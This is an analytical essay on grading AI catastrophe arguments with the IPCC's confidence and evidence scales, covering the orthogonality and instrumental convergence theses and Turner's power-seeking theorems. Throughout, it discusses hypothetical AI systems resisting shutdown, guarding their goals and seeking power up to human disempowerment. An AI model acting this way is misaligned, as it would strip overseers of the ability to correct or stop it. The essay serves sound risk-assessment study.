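# Grading conceptual arguments as evidence in AI catastrophe risk assessment

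## How does the IPCC rate evidence?

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so much of their case consists of reasoning. Other fields that advise governments on large, uncertain dangers have formal systems for grading what they know. The best-known system belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for 195 governments. IPCC authors rate their main findings by how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Climate scientists built this system for a subject with thermometers, ice cores and physical models, and it is unclear how to apply it to an untested argument.

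Assessments of AI catastrophe risk rely heavily on two conceptual arguments. A conceptual argument rests mainly on definitions, logic, mathematics or general premises, with little or no support from new observations. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few means, such as survival and resources, because these serve almost any goal.

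### Evidence and agreement

The IPCC's current scale comes from the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, November 2010). The note set out a common vocabulary for the panel's three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and the ways of limiting it. In the previous assessment, the physical science group mostly stated probabilities, the impacts group mixed two scales, and the third group used only words about evidence and agreement, according to the groups' co-chairs in the IPCC's *Annex A*, which compares the old guidance with the new.

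A team of authors begins by considering the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence for a finding, and sums these up by calling the evidence limited, medium or robust. As examples of evidence, Mastrandrea and colleagues list "mechanistic understanding, theory, data, models, expert judgment". The list is open-ended and unranked. Theory therefore counts as evidence, and an assessor could not reject the AI arguments merely for being theoretical. But the note gives no guidance on how much weight a theory should get when nobody has checked it. Climate scientists seldom have to rely on a wholly unchecked theory, because the physics they use has a long record of laboratory and field tests.

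The team then judges agreement as low, medium or high. Agreement means consensus across the scientific community. It differs from consistency, which is whether the pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. For example, ten weak studies can be consistent without convincing most specialists.

Three levels of evidence and three of agreement make a grid of nine cells. The cell that a finding falls into determines what the authors may report about it:

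| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two summary terms | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two summary terms | Confidence level or probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two summary terms |
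| **Low agreement** | The two summary terms only | No specific rule | Confidence or probability if possible, otherwise the two summary terms |

"Summary terms" are the pair of words for the cell, such as "limited evidence, high agreement". Three of the less favourable cells have no specific rule, so author teams must use their judgement for those cells.

Confidence combines the two ratings into one of five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. It increases as evidence becomes more robust and agreement higher, but no formula converts a cell of the grid into a level, so two teams could assign different levels to the same cell without breaking a rule. Mastrandrea and colleagues want IPCC authors to present findings of low and very low confidence only for "areas of major concern", and to explain why they present them. A possible catastrophe would presumably count as such an area.

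### One finding on the grid

One example is the finding that the world's climate has warmed since the middle of the twentieth century. The evidence is of several types: thermometer readings on land, temperatures measured at sea, shrinking glaciers and snow cover, and rising sea level. There is a lot of it, and scientists know the instruments and their faults well. It is also consistent, which matters more than the number of readings because each type of evidence has its own possible errors and the same error is unlikely to affect them all. Growing cities, for example, could have warmed the weather stations inside them, but that would not explain shrinking glaciers or rising seas. The evidence is therefore robust. Agreement among climate scientists is also high, so the finding falls in the top right-hand cell, with very high confidence.

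Paragraph 5 of the note allows authors to drop the qualifiers and state a finding as fact where evidence and understanding are overwhelming. The IPCC had already done so in 2007, when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

The cause of the warming took longer to establish, because scientists had to link the observed changes quantitatively to particular drivers. In 1996 the IPCC wrote only that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it judged that most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century was "very likely" due to the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity. The term "very likely" comes from a separate scale, which the IPCC uses to express probability.

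### Confidence and likelihood

Likelihood is a vocabulary for probabilities. Each term stands for a range:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose (anything very likely is also likely), and the note treats their boundaries as fuzzy. A likelihood can come from statistics, model runs or formally collected expert opinion.

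In the IPCC's system, confidence in a finding is distinct from the probability of an outcome. Someone who has rolled an ordinary die a few thousand times can have very high confidence, the top rating, that a six comes up about one time in six, even though rolling a six is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. If asked how often an unfamiliar object lands on its red side, the same person would have no basis for any number. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to write "about as likely as not" in such cases, when they mean that they do not know.

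Earlier IPCC guidance blurred this distinction by attaching numbers to the confidence levels. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. In response, the IPCC's co-chairs made confidence purely qualitative and restricted likelihood to well-defined outcomes on which authors have probabilistic information and high or very high confidence. These conditions matter for AI, where people often put a percentage on "catastrophe" without defining it, and the number usually summarises a personal judgement. Under the 2010 rules, a team that rated the underlying evidence as limited should not normally publish such a figure.

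The division has been hard to keep in practice. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, studied how IPCC authors used the vocabulary in three special reports published after the fifth assessment. Critics had already said that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales remained unclear.

### The rules that bear on untested reasoning

Several of the note's instructions, written with climate findings in mind, have direct consequences for an argument that rests on reasoning.

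Mastrandrea and colleagues hold that evidence tends to be strongest when several independent lines of good quality agree. Independence is the hard criterion to apply to arguments. Twenty papers that restate one chain of reasoning count as a single line of evidence, because a flaw in a shared premise would undermine them all. An argument from economics and one from evolutionary biology might count as two lines, provided they don't rely on the same assumption about what agents are like.

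Authors must also give a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes how they weighed the evidence and agreement behind a finding. It may cover the standards of evidence they applied, how they reconciled different lines of evidence, and the assumptions on which the finding depends. This rule suits conceptual arguments rather well, because a philosopher who sets out numbered premises has already written much of the traceable account, and readers can see which premise to dispute.

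When one finding depends on another, Mastrandrea and colleagues direct authors to evaluate and report the certainty of each separately, an approach they think especially apt where the consequences are grave. For example, engineers can be very sure that a coastal airport would flood if the sea rose by two metres, even if such a rise this century is improbable. Much reasoning about AI is also conditional, such as the claim that if a system had goals of a certain sort and pursued them with enough skill, it would try to gain resources. This conditional might earn a good rating while its "if" clause earns a poor one, so an assessor who followed the note could not apply the conditional's rating to the bare claim that AI systems will seek resources.

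Paragraph 11A, the strictest of the instructions, applies where a variable is ambiguous or the processes behind it are "poorly known or not amenable to measurement". Authors then assign no confidence level. They report the summary terms for evidence and agreement, and explain the governing factors, key indicators and how these relate to one another. The goals of a future AI system look like a clear case, since there is no agreed way to measure them and researchers only partly understand how training produces them.

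There is a narrow way around this. Paragraph 11 deals with variables, meaning quantities that somebody could measure or calculate, and the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations are possible, so a strict reader could conclude that 11A does not apply to it. The instrumental convergence thesis comes closer to describing a variable, because it concerns how strongly agents would tend towards certain means. Paragraph 11B may fit it better, since it covers effects whose direction is known but whose size is not, and it lets authors assign confidence when they can. Reasoning often establishes the direction of an effect but not its size. Whether 11A or 11B applies would then depend on how well anyone understands the process that is supposed to push agents towards those means, which is the point in dispute.

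Losing the confidence level matters less than it may seem. The IPCC's third working group rated its findings only by evidence and agreement throughout the 2007 assessment. "Limited evidence, medium agreement" is a valid rating on this scale, and it is more useful to a policymaker than a confidence level that the assessors could not defend.

At the other end, a proved theorem seems to fall under paragraph 5 and so to need no qualifier, but only as a statement about the mathematical model in which it holds. The claim that real machines resemble the model would need its own rating.

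Mastrandrea and colleagues warn in the note that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before discussion begins. They add that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of a system or from competing conceptual frameworks. Both dangers are probably greater in a small field whose members have read the same few books.

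Weak evidence for a danger does not justify ignoring it. The IPCC guidance note encourages author teams to describe the tails of a distribution, meaning improbable outcomes with very large effects, and to use words where they have no numbers.

### The seventh assessment cycle

The IPCC began its seventh cycle in 2023, and as of December 2026 the 2010 note appears to remain in force. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), prepared by the steering committee of a February 2026 workshop in Reading on methods of assessment, still cites the note as the guidance and reproduces its grid, though the panel has not endorsed the paper. The committee sees room for supplementary guidance on particular lines of evidence, with ideas borrowed from the systems that medical reviewers use. Uncertainty language is also missing from the twelve cross-cutting topics that the IPCC (2025) recorded from the meeting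 that planned its next report.

Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including the lead author of the 2010 note, complain in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a transparent, repeatable process. Their remedy relies on systematic reviews and is designed for quantitative studies of policies already in force, so it would do little for a theory without data. The working groups may still add their own guidance. They have time to do so because governments again put off a decision in December 2026 on when the reports will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

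### Valid, sound, a priori, empirical

The IPCC and philosophers use the word "validity" differently. When Mastrandrea and colleagues refer to confidence in the validity of a finding, they mean roughly confidence that the finding is correct. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, even if those premises are false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

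Suppose a café has one door. Anyone with a key to it can get in, and Anna has a key, so Anna can get in. This argument is valid because nobody could consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion. If the owner has bolted the door from the inside, a key is no longer enough, so the first premise is false and the argument is valid but unsound. The reverse argument, that Anna can get in and therefore has a key, is invalid because the owner might have let her in.

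The two checks call for different kinds of work. Anyone can establish that the café argument is valid just by thinking about it, and philosophers call this kind of knowledge a priori. To find out whether the door is bolted, somebody has to go and try it, and knowledge that depends on observation is called empirical. A priori reasoning can still go wrong, since people make mistakes in long proofs and overlook ambiguities in short ones. A conceptual argument may also contain an empirical premise like the one about the key, a general statement about how things work that everybody accepts because it has usually been true.

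The IPCC's grid has no separate entry for logical validity. An invalid argument would presumably be rated lower for quality, but a valid one gets no definite credit for its validity, so its rating depends on the support for its premises. For the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, some of those premises are definitions and others are claims about the machines people will build.

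## What do the orthogonality and instrumental convergence arguments claim?

Writers on AI risk use "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" for several claims of very different strength. The weakest are close to definitions, and the strongest are forecasts about how future AI systems will behave. An assessor using the IPCC's grid would need to know which claim was meant before rating it.

### A chess robot and its off switch

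The idea that machines with quite different goals would adopt the same means owes much to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a published conference talk about the paper, is a robot that plays chess. If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more games, so plans that allow this score badly by the robot's own measure. Extra energy, matter and computing time would let it play better or more often, so plans that obtain them score well, and nothing in the goal of playing chess counts against taking them from people. If somebody changed the goal, the robot would stop playing chess, so its best plans would protect the goal as well. These behaviours follow from the goal and the ability to plan, without anybody programming in a wish to survive.

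The argument also assumes that advanced systems will behave like rational agents, an idea Omohundro takes from economics. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis would go round in circles, paying for every trip and ending up no better off. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that nobody can exploit through such inconsistencies behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, its utility, and chose the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Omohundro expects a system that can rewrite its own software to find and remove its inconsistencies, and so to become this kind of agent.

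This is a linking assumption, a premise that connects an abstract model to real systems. Even the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shares most of Omohundro's conclusions, doubts part of it. He points out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker has little reason to spend effort on perfect consistency.

Omohundro calls the robot's tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Somebody might therefore still design a chess robot that lets people turn it off, though how difficult that would be is an engineering question. Omohundro also allows for exceptions, such as a system that adds revenge to its own goals because a threat it would really carry out can deter an enemy. *AI prediction case study 5*, an early exercise in classifying forecasts about AI, puts the whole argument under "philosophical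 arguments and expert judgement".

### Bostrom's two theses

Later writers often quote Bostrom's wording of both theses. His orthogonality thesis covers "more or less any" final goal, which leaves room for exceptions, and concerns only what is possible "in principle". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a step towards something else.

Bostrom warns against imagining all minds as roughly human. An alien would probably care about things like food or injury because it had evolved, but a computer program need not care about either. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He accepts some minor limits on how intelligence and goals can be combined. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals,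 and an intelligent system that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis has a precedent in the work of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anybody to act. On his view, a person who believes that a charity does good will give money only if they also want to do good. If Hume was right, a mind could learn everything there is to know, including about morality, without acquiring any particular goal.

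Bostrom cites Hume's theory as support but does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Engineers might also build a powerful planning system in which nothing corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

In discussing the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom names five things he expects many intelligent agents to pursue as means to their final goals: survival, keeping those goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

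Bostrom qualifies most of his claims about instrumental goals. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for its own intelligence, and the sea squirt larva digests part of its brain once it has settled on a rock. An agent's equally powerful rivals may have already taken the available resources. Bostrom's most alarming conclusion, that an agent would seek unlimited resources, applies mainly to a single superintelligent agent that has no serious opponents and can settle space using few resources. Such an agent might keep acquiring resources even if its goal were to make just 32 paperclips, since it could always use more resources to recheck its count. This holds only if checking doesn't sacrifice anything the agent cares about and it has nothing better to do.

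### Three strengths of orthogonality

The weakest version of orthogonality is that a highly intelligent mind with a strange or harmful goal is possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, draws attention to the words "could be" and notes that Bostrom supposes only that somebody could program a superintelligence with stable and overwhelming final goals.

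Ordinary game-playing software makes this version easy to accept. A simple chess program looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one that scores best under some rule. If a programmer reverses the rule, the same search will look just as thoroughly for ways to lose. Odd goals are possible almost by definition for any machine that consists of a planner and a separate scoring rule, because nothing in the planner restricts the rule. Anyone who denies this possibility would have to show that planning ability stops being separable from goals once that ability is high enough.

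A stronger version is that such a mind would be no harder to build than a benevolent one. Bostrom doesn't include this in the thesis. He says in a footnote that orthogonality concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be difficult in practice. But he also thinks it "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal in code, since a few lines could specify the digits of pi and nobody knows how to specify human welfare. It is less obvious for systems that developers train on human writing and then adjust with human feedback, because a single-minded interest in pi might be quite hard to produce that way. The stronger version therefore depends on how the mind is built.

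The strongest version is that the systems people train are likely to end up with goals that nobody intended. The other two versions give it very little support, just as knowing that a bag could contain a black marble gives you little idea of how many it contains. The evidence for the strongest version comes from experience with training. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the general difficulty as one of proxies. Developers usually train a system on something they can measure, such as a score or a person's approval, which is correlated with what they want but not identical to it. In one case, developers wanted a program to complete a boat race and rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

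Examples like this are observations, so the strongest version of orthogonality is the least purely conceptual of the three. But they come from weak systems doing simple tasks, and Carlsmith concedes that each one looks easy to fix. The inference to much more capable systems still relies on reasoning.

### Would a sufficiently intelligent machine be good?

Some moral philosophers would reject even the weakest version of the orthogonality thesis. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and motivational internalists hold that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without having some motivation to act on it. Someone who accepts both views can argue that a superintelligence would discover moral facts as it does other facts, and would then have a motive to respect them.

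Bostrom replies that orthogonality can be true even if both views are correct. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom is willing to grant that, because the man could still be brilliant at planning how to get what he prefers. A machine might likewise lack whatever faculty is needed to understand moral facts fully and still be very good at prediction and planning. It could presumably also predict human behaviour without that faculty, since doing so would only require knowing what people believe about right and wrong.

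The reply succeeds because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, and Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) object to this definition. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, list their paper among the few scholarly works that oppose the case for existential risk. Müller and Cannon think the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could surpass and overpower humanity requires general intelligence, while orthogonality requires only instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at achieving given ends. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid, even if each premise is true in its own sense. If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, orthogonality becomes doubtful, since a generally intelligent agent could presumably reflect on its goals and revise them.

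One answer to Müller and Cannon's objection is to avoid the word "intelligence". Carlsmith mostly does this, describing the systems that worry him by their abilities. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering and persuasion. They also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would bring about. A machine with these abilities would be equally dangerous whether or not it counted as generally intelligent. This leaves one part of the objection, the empirical question of whether training that produces these abilities would also produce a tendency to reconsider harmful goals. Even if it did, the machine would need some standard for judging its goals, and that standard might itself be bad.

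### From useful to likely to catastrophic

Bostrom states instrumental convergence as two claims joined by the word "implying". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates them and adds a third. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that these agents would likely pursue them so far that, if the agents succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

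Goal Realization is nearly true by definition. Carlsmith says power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", since having power is, roughly, being able to bring about what one wants. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Self-Aware Systems, 2016), a post on Omohundro's website, begins its sentence about resources by supposing that "your goal is to play good chess" and that more resources help. A reader who grants both has little left to dispute. Facts about the world matter only to the question of how many goals are like chess. A program whose goal is to switch itself off by noon, for example, would gain nothing from being able to run longer.

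Goal Pursuit is harder to establish because it concerns agents, which usually have more than one goal. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he applies the same point to survival. Even if survival helps an agent achieve one of its goals, it may not help with the whole set. For example, a household robot might have the goals of keeping the kitchen clean and doing as its owner asks. Staying switched on helps it clean, but if its owner asks it to switch off, staying on would defeat the other goal.

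A defender of Bostrom could reply that "final goal" should mean everything an agent cares about, weighed together. This closes the gap between the two claims but makes Goal Realization much less secure. Seizing power does not serve an overall goal that includes leaving people in charge, so the claim that power serves almost any overall goal now depends on what AI systems will actually care about.

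Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is also a claim about how far agents would go in pursuing a goal. In Thorstad's example, most people want some money, but far fewer would commit a serious crime for it, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because they would fail and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing.

Carlsmith had already addressed the comparison with humans. People live among rough equals, under laws and moral scruples, so for most of them seeking great power isn't worth it. He notes that hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. An advanced AI system might be able to gain power almost as easily. The example supports Goal Pursuit well, but it is weaker support for the catastrophic version, because picking up the cheque hurts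 nobody. Thorstad's bank robber, who gets the money at other people's expense, is closer to the catastrophic case.

Another common objection is that humans seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems will not share this history. Carlsmith replies that the argument does not rely on an analogy with humans, since power would be useful to an AI system whatever its origins. But he takes seriously a stronger form of the objection, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can try to select against power-seeking, and that it may be fairly easy to train out.

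Southan, Ward and Semler raise a timing problem for one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning it does not mean neglecting the means to a goal the agent still has. One possible reply is that the agent chooses while it still has the old goal and can foresee that a change would make success less likely. Even if that reply fails, the problem does not obviously extend to survival or resources. Thorstad also lists Sharadin among the critics of instrumental convergence. Sharadin has doubts about the idea of promoting a goal, which Bostrom's thesis assumes.

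### The theses inside Carlsmith's argument

Neither thesis implies catastrophe by itself. An argument for catastrophe also needs claims about technology, commerce and human responses, and Carlsmith's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy makes such an argument in six premises. A shorter version appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which Thorstad co-edited although he disputes Carlsmith's argument. The table uses Thorstad's labels for the premises. In the original, each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

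| Premise | Where the theses enter |
|---|---|
| Possibility: by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with the abilities Carlsmith describes | Neither |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Neither |
| Alignment Difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | Orthogonality in its strongest version, and instrumental convergence |
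| Power-Seeking: some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, over $1 trillion of damage | Instrumental convergence, as Goal Pursuit |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Instrumental convergence, as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | Neither |

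Orthogonality does not appear in the six premises. Its weak version only removes one reason for optimism, the hope that a clever enough machine would automatically be good. The Alignment Difficulty premise needs the version about training. Instrumental convergence also supports this premise, because if power helps with almost any goal, developers will struggle to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power.

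Carlsmith states instrumental convergence more carefully than Bostrom. He claims that if a system with the listed abilities sometimes plans in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, then by default we should expect some inputs to lead it to seek power in unintended ways. These can be any inputs compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe, so a system that would misbehave only in some bizarre situation still counts. The Power-Seeking premise, however, is about inputs that deployed systems actually receive. An argument could therefore succeed for the wider range of inputs and show little about ordinary use.

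Carlsmith also insists that instrumental convergence is "not a conceptual claim, but rather an empirical claim". For example, an AI system that runs an electrical grid might send power only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. It might plan cleverly towards this mistaken objective and yet never consider plans that involve gaining control over people. Training might even encourage this blind spot. Carlsmith suspects that the blind spot would be delicate to achieve in a system that understands how useful power is, but he presents this as an impression, and it is one of the places where he thinks his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Although the claim is empirical, the argument for it is still conceptual in the sense used here, because most of its support comes from reasoning about planners.

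### How much misalignment is enough?

Several writers defend the strong claim by arguing that developers will deploy misaligned systems, and that these systems would seek power to a catastrophic degree. A system is misaligned, roughly, if it has goals people did not intend or would not want. Thorstad thinks the term "misaligned" is too broad. An AI system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and some misalignment like this would not be surprising. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the loss.

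The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates how this might happen with a well-known story. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put the scenario to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which rejected the plan and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that future systems will not need crude, literal instructions, and that broad training leaves less room for strange goals.

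Thorstad's exchange with the model weakens Russell's story as a forecast, since the story relies on a machine misreading a request that even a fairly old language model understood. The exchange is much weaker evidence about what a system would do. Orthogonality separates knowing what people value from being motivated by it, so a system could describe human morality perfectly while pursuing something else. Thorstad's own complaint, that nobody has shown misalignment will grow to the required degree, doesn't depend on this example.

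An argument can therefore strongly support a weak version of a thesis but give little support to a stronger one, even when every sentence in it is true. Reasoning about what would help an agent is enough to establish Goal Realization. Goal Pursuit also requires premises about what else the agent values and how it makes decisions, and the catastrophic version requires further premises about how far the agent would go. A key to the café would be useful to almost anybody who wants something inside, but most people who want coffee are not trying to steal one, and more examples of useful keys would not change this.

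When versions of the argument are confused, a defender can answer objections with the near-definition and then carry on as if the forecast had survived, while a critic can refute the forecast and dismiss the whole subject. Some recent statements of the argument are more guarded. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, present it as holding "under certain assumptions". The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, confines it to AI systems with long-term goals, which "may be inclined" to seek power.

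Thorstad's strongest claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, may be broader than the argument needs. It covers a wide range of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power. If companies deploy a great many systems, a small proportion might do enough damage. But a writer who argues this way can no longer rely on the idea that almost any goal leads to power-seeking. They must explain why developers would build and release the few dangerous ones, and why people and other AI systems would fail to stop them.

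Thorstad thinks the informal arguments have not convinced their opponents, and that this is why a growing number of theorists have tried to prove mathematically that agents would seek power.

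## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

Some researchers expected intelligent machines to seek resources and power, and others replied that this view projected human instincts onto software. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a claim that did not involve psychology. Their paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published at a conference in 2021), contains the best-known power-seeking theorem, and several later theorems build on it.

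### A small world with an off switch

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI where programs learn from rewards. The model has a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects each time it is there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the largest total reward.

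The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value if γ is 0.5 and about 90% if γ is 0.99. An agent with γ close to 1 is therefore far-sighted, and at exactly 1 only its long-run average reward matters.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. One way leads to shutdown, where it stays for ever. The other leads to a hub, from which it must go on to room A, B or C and stay there for ever. Adding up the discounted rewards on each side shows that shutdown is the better choice when:

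reward of shutdown > (1 − γ) × reward of hub + γ × reward of the best room

With γ at 0.99, the hub gets only 1% of the weight in this comparison, so the agent in effect goes to the highest of the four lasting rewards.

Four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three rewards can go to the three rooms in six orders. So shutdown is best in 25% of the assignments, and going to the hub is best in the other 75%.

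Turner and colleagues call the set of all relabellings of a reward function its orbit. They say a statement is true for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many relabellings support it as contradict it.

The proof pairs each relabelling in which shutdown is best with one in which going to the hub is best, by swapping the rewards of shutdown and room A. No two of these relabellings share a partner, so shutdown can't be best in more than half of all relabellings. The argument works for any starting rewards, provided that the larger side of the fork contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that renaming some states would turn the smaller side's options into some of the larger side's.

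Turner and colleagues prove one version of the result for every discount rate, but it requires a very exact copy, including the timing. The fork doesn't meet that requirement, because shutdown is one step away and the rooms are two. A looser condition is enough for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, and this version covers shutdown. That version need not hold for other agents. For example, an agent that looked only one step ahead would compare shutdown with the hub itself, and if the hub's reward were part of the shuffle, the agent would prefer each one half the time.

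### What "power" means in the theorem

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, where the average is over many possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [best achievable total from s − reward of s]

The definition of power subtracts the reward of s because the agent is already in s and cannot influence that reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

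Suppose the agent is at the fork and every reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown gives it a single lasting reward, which averages 0.5. The hub lets it choose the best of three such rewards, which averages 0.75. The hub therefore has more power than shutdown, and an agent that moves there is seeking power in the theorem's sense.

This notion of power is narrower than the ordinary one. Once the agent has settled in room A, its power is 0.5 again, the same as if it had been switched off. This world has nobody else for it to control or take resources from.

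However, the theorem is not true merely by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a map on which going north gives the agent more power than going north-east (0.75 against 0.67), although north-east is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn reward functions. Power is an average over goals, so large gains on a few goals can raise it even if another direction is better for most goals.

Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, optimal agents that maximise their average reward tend to avoid shutdown. They conjecture that optimal policies would also accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". They caution that they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power, and note that real environments are often only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal.

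### Who chooses the relabelling?

Suppose a company trains agents for the fork, and 90% of them prefer shutdown when somebody asks for it. Suppose also that the goals of the remaining 10% are spread evenly over the 24 relabellings, so a quarter of those agents prefer shutdown too. The total share that prefers shutdown is then 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.25, or 92.5%.

The theorem still holds, since 18 of the 24 relabellings favour the hub. But it no longer describes the company's agents, because most of them got their goals from training, which did not choose among the relabellings at random. The remaining 7.5% could still be alarming. Copies of one trained system would presumably share its goals, so the figure might mean a one-in-thirteen chance that every copy resists.

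Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they count every relabelling equally, though some may be more likely in practice. In their discussion they add that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering that the theorem does not establish.

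Turner (2022) drew a much stronger lesson in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most goals conflict with ours. He also predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. Both statements are about possible objectives, so applying them to the agents people will actually build requires assuming that those agents' objectives resemble a random draw.

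In a footnote to their follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) warn that capable learning algorithms do not necessarily produce systems that are best understood as maximising their reward. Reward adjusts the network during training, and what the network then does in new situations is a separate matter. They cite Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. If Turner is right, a theorem about which behaviour is optimal for a reward function can be correct and still leave open what a system trained on that reward will do.

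### Agents that are not optimal

The follow-up paper replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability, which applies to decision procedures with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure retargetable if, whenever a setting leads it to choose one kind of outcome, some rearrangement of that setting would lead it to choose another kind. At the fork, for example, every setting that leads to shutdown has three rearrangements that lead to the hub, one for each room. So at least three times as many settings lead to the hub as to shutdown.

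They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign three different values to these outcomes, and death is best in two of them. Some procedures that optimise nothing are also retargetable. One such procedure takes a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. A procedure that always runs into the ghost is not retargetable, because no setting changes what it does.

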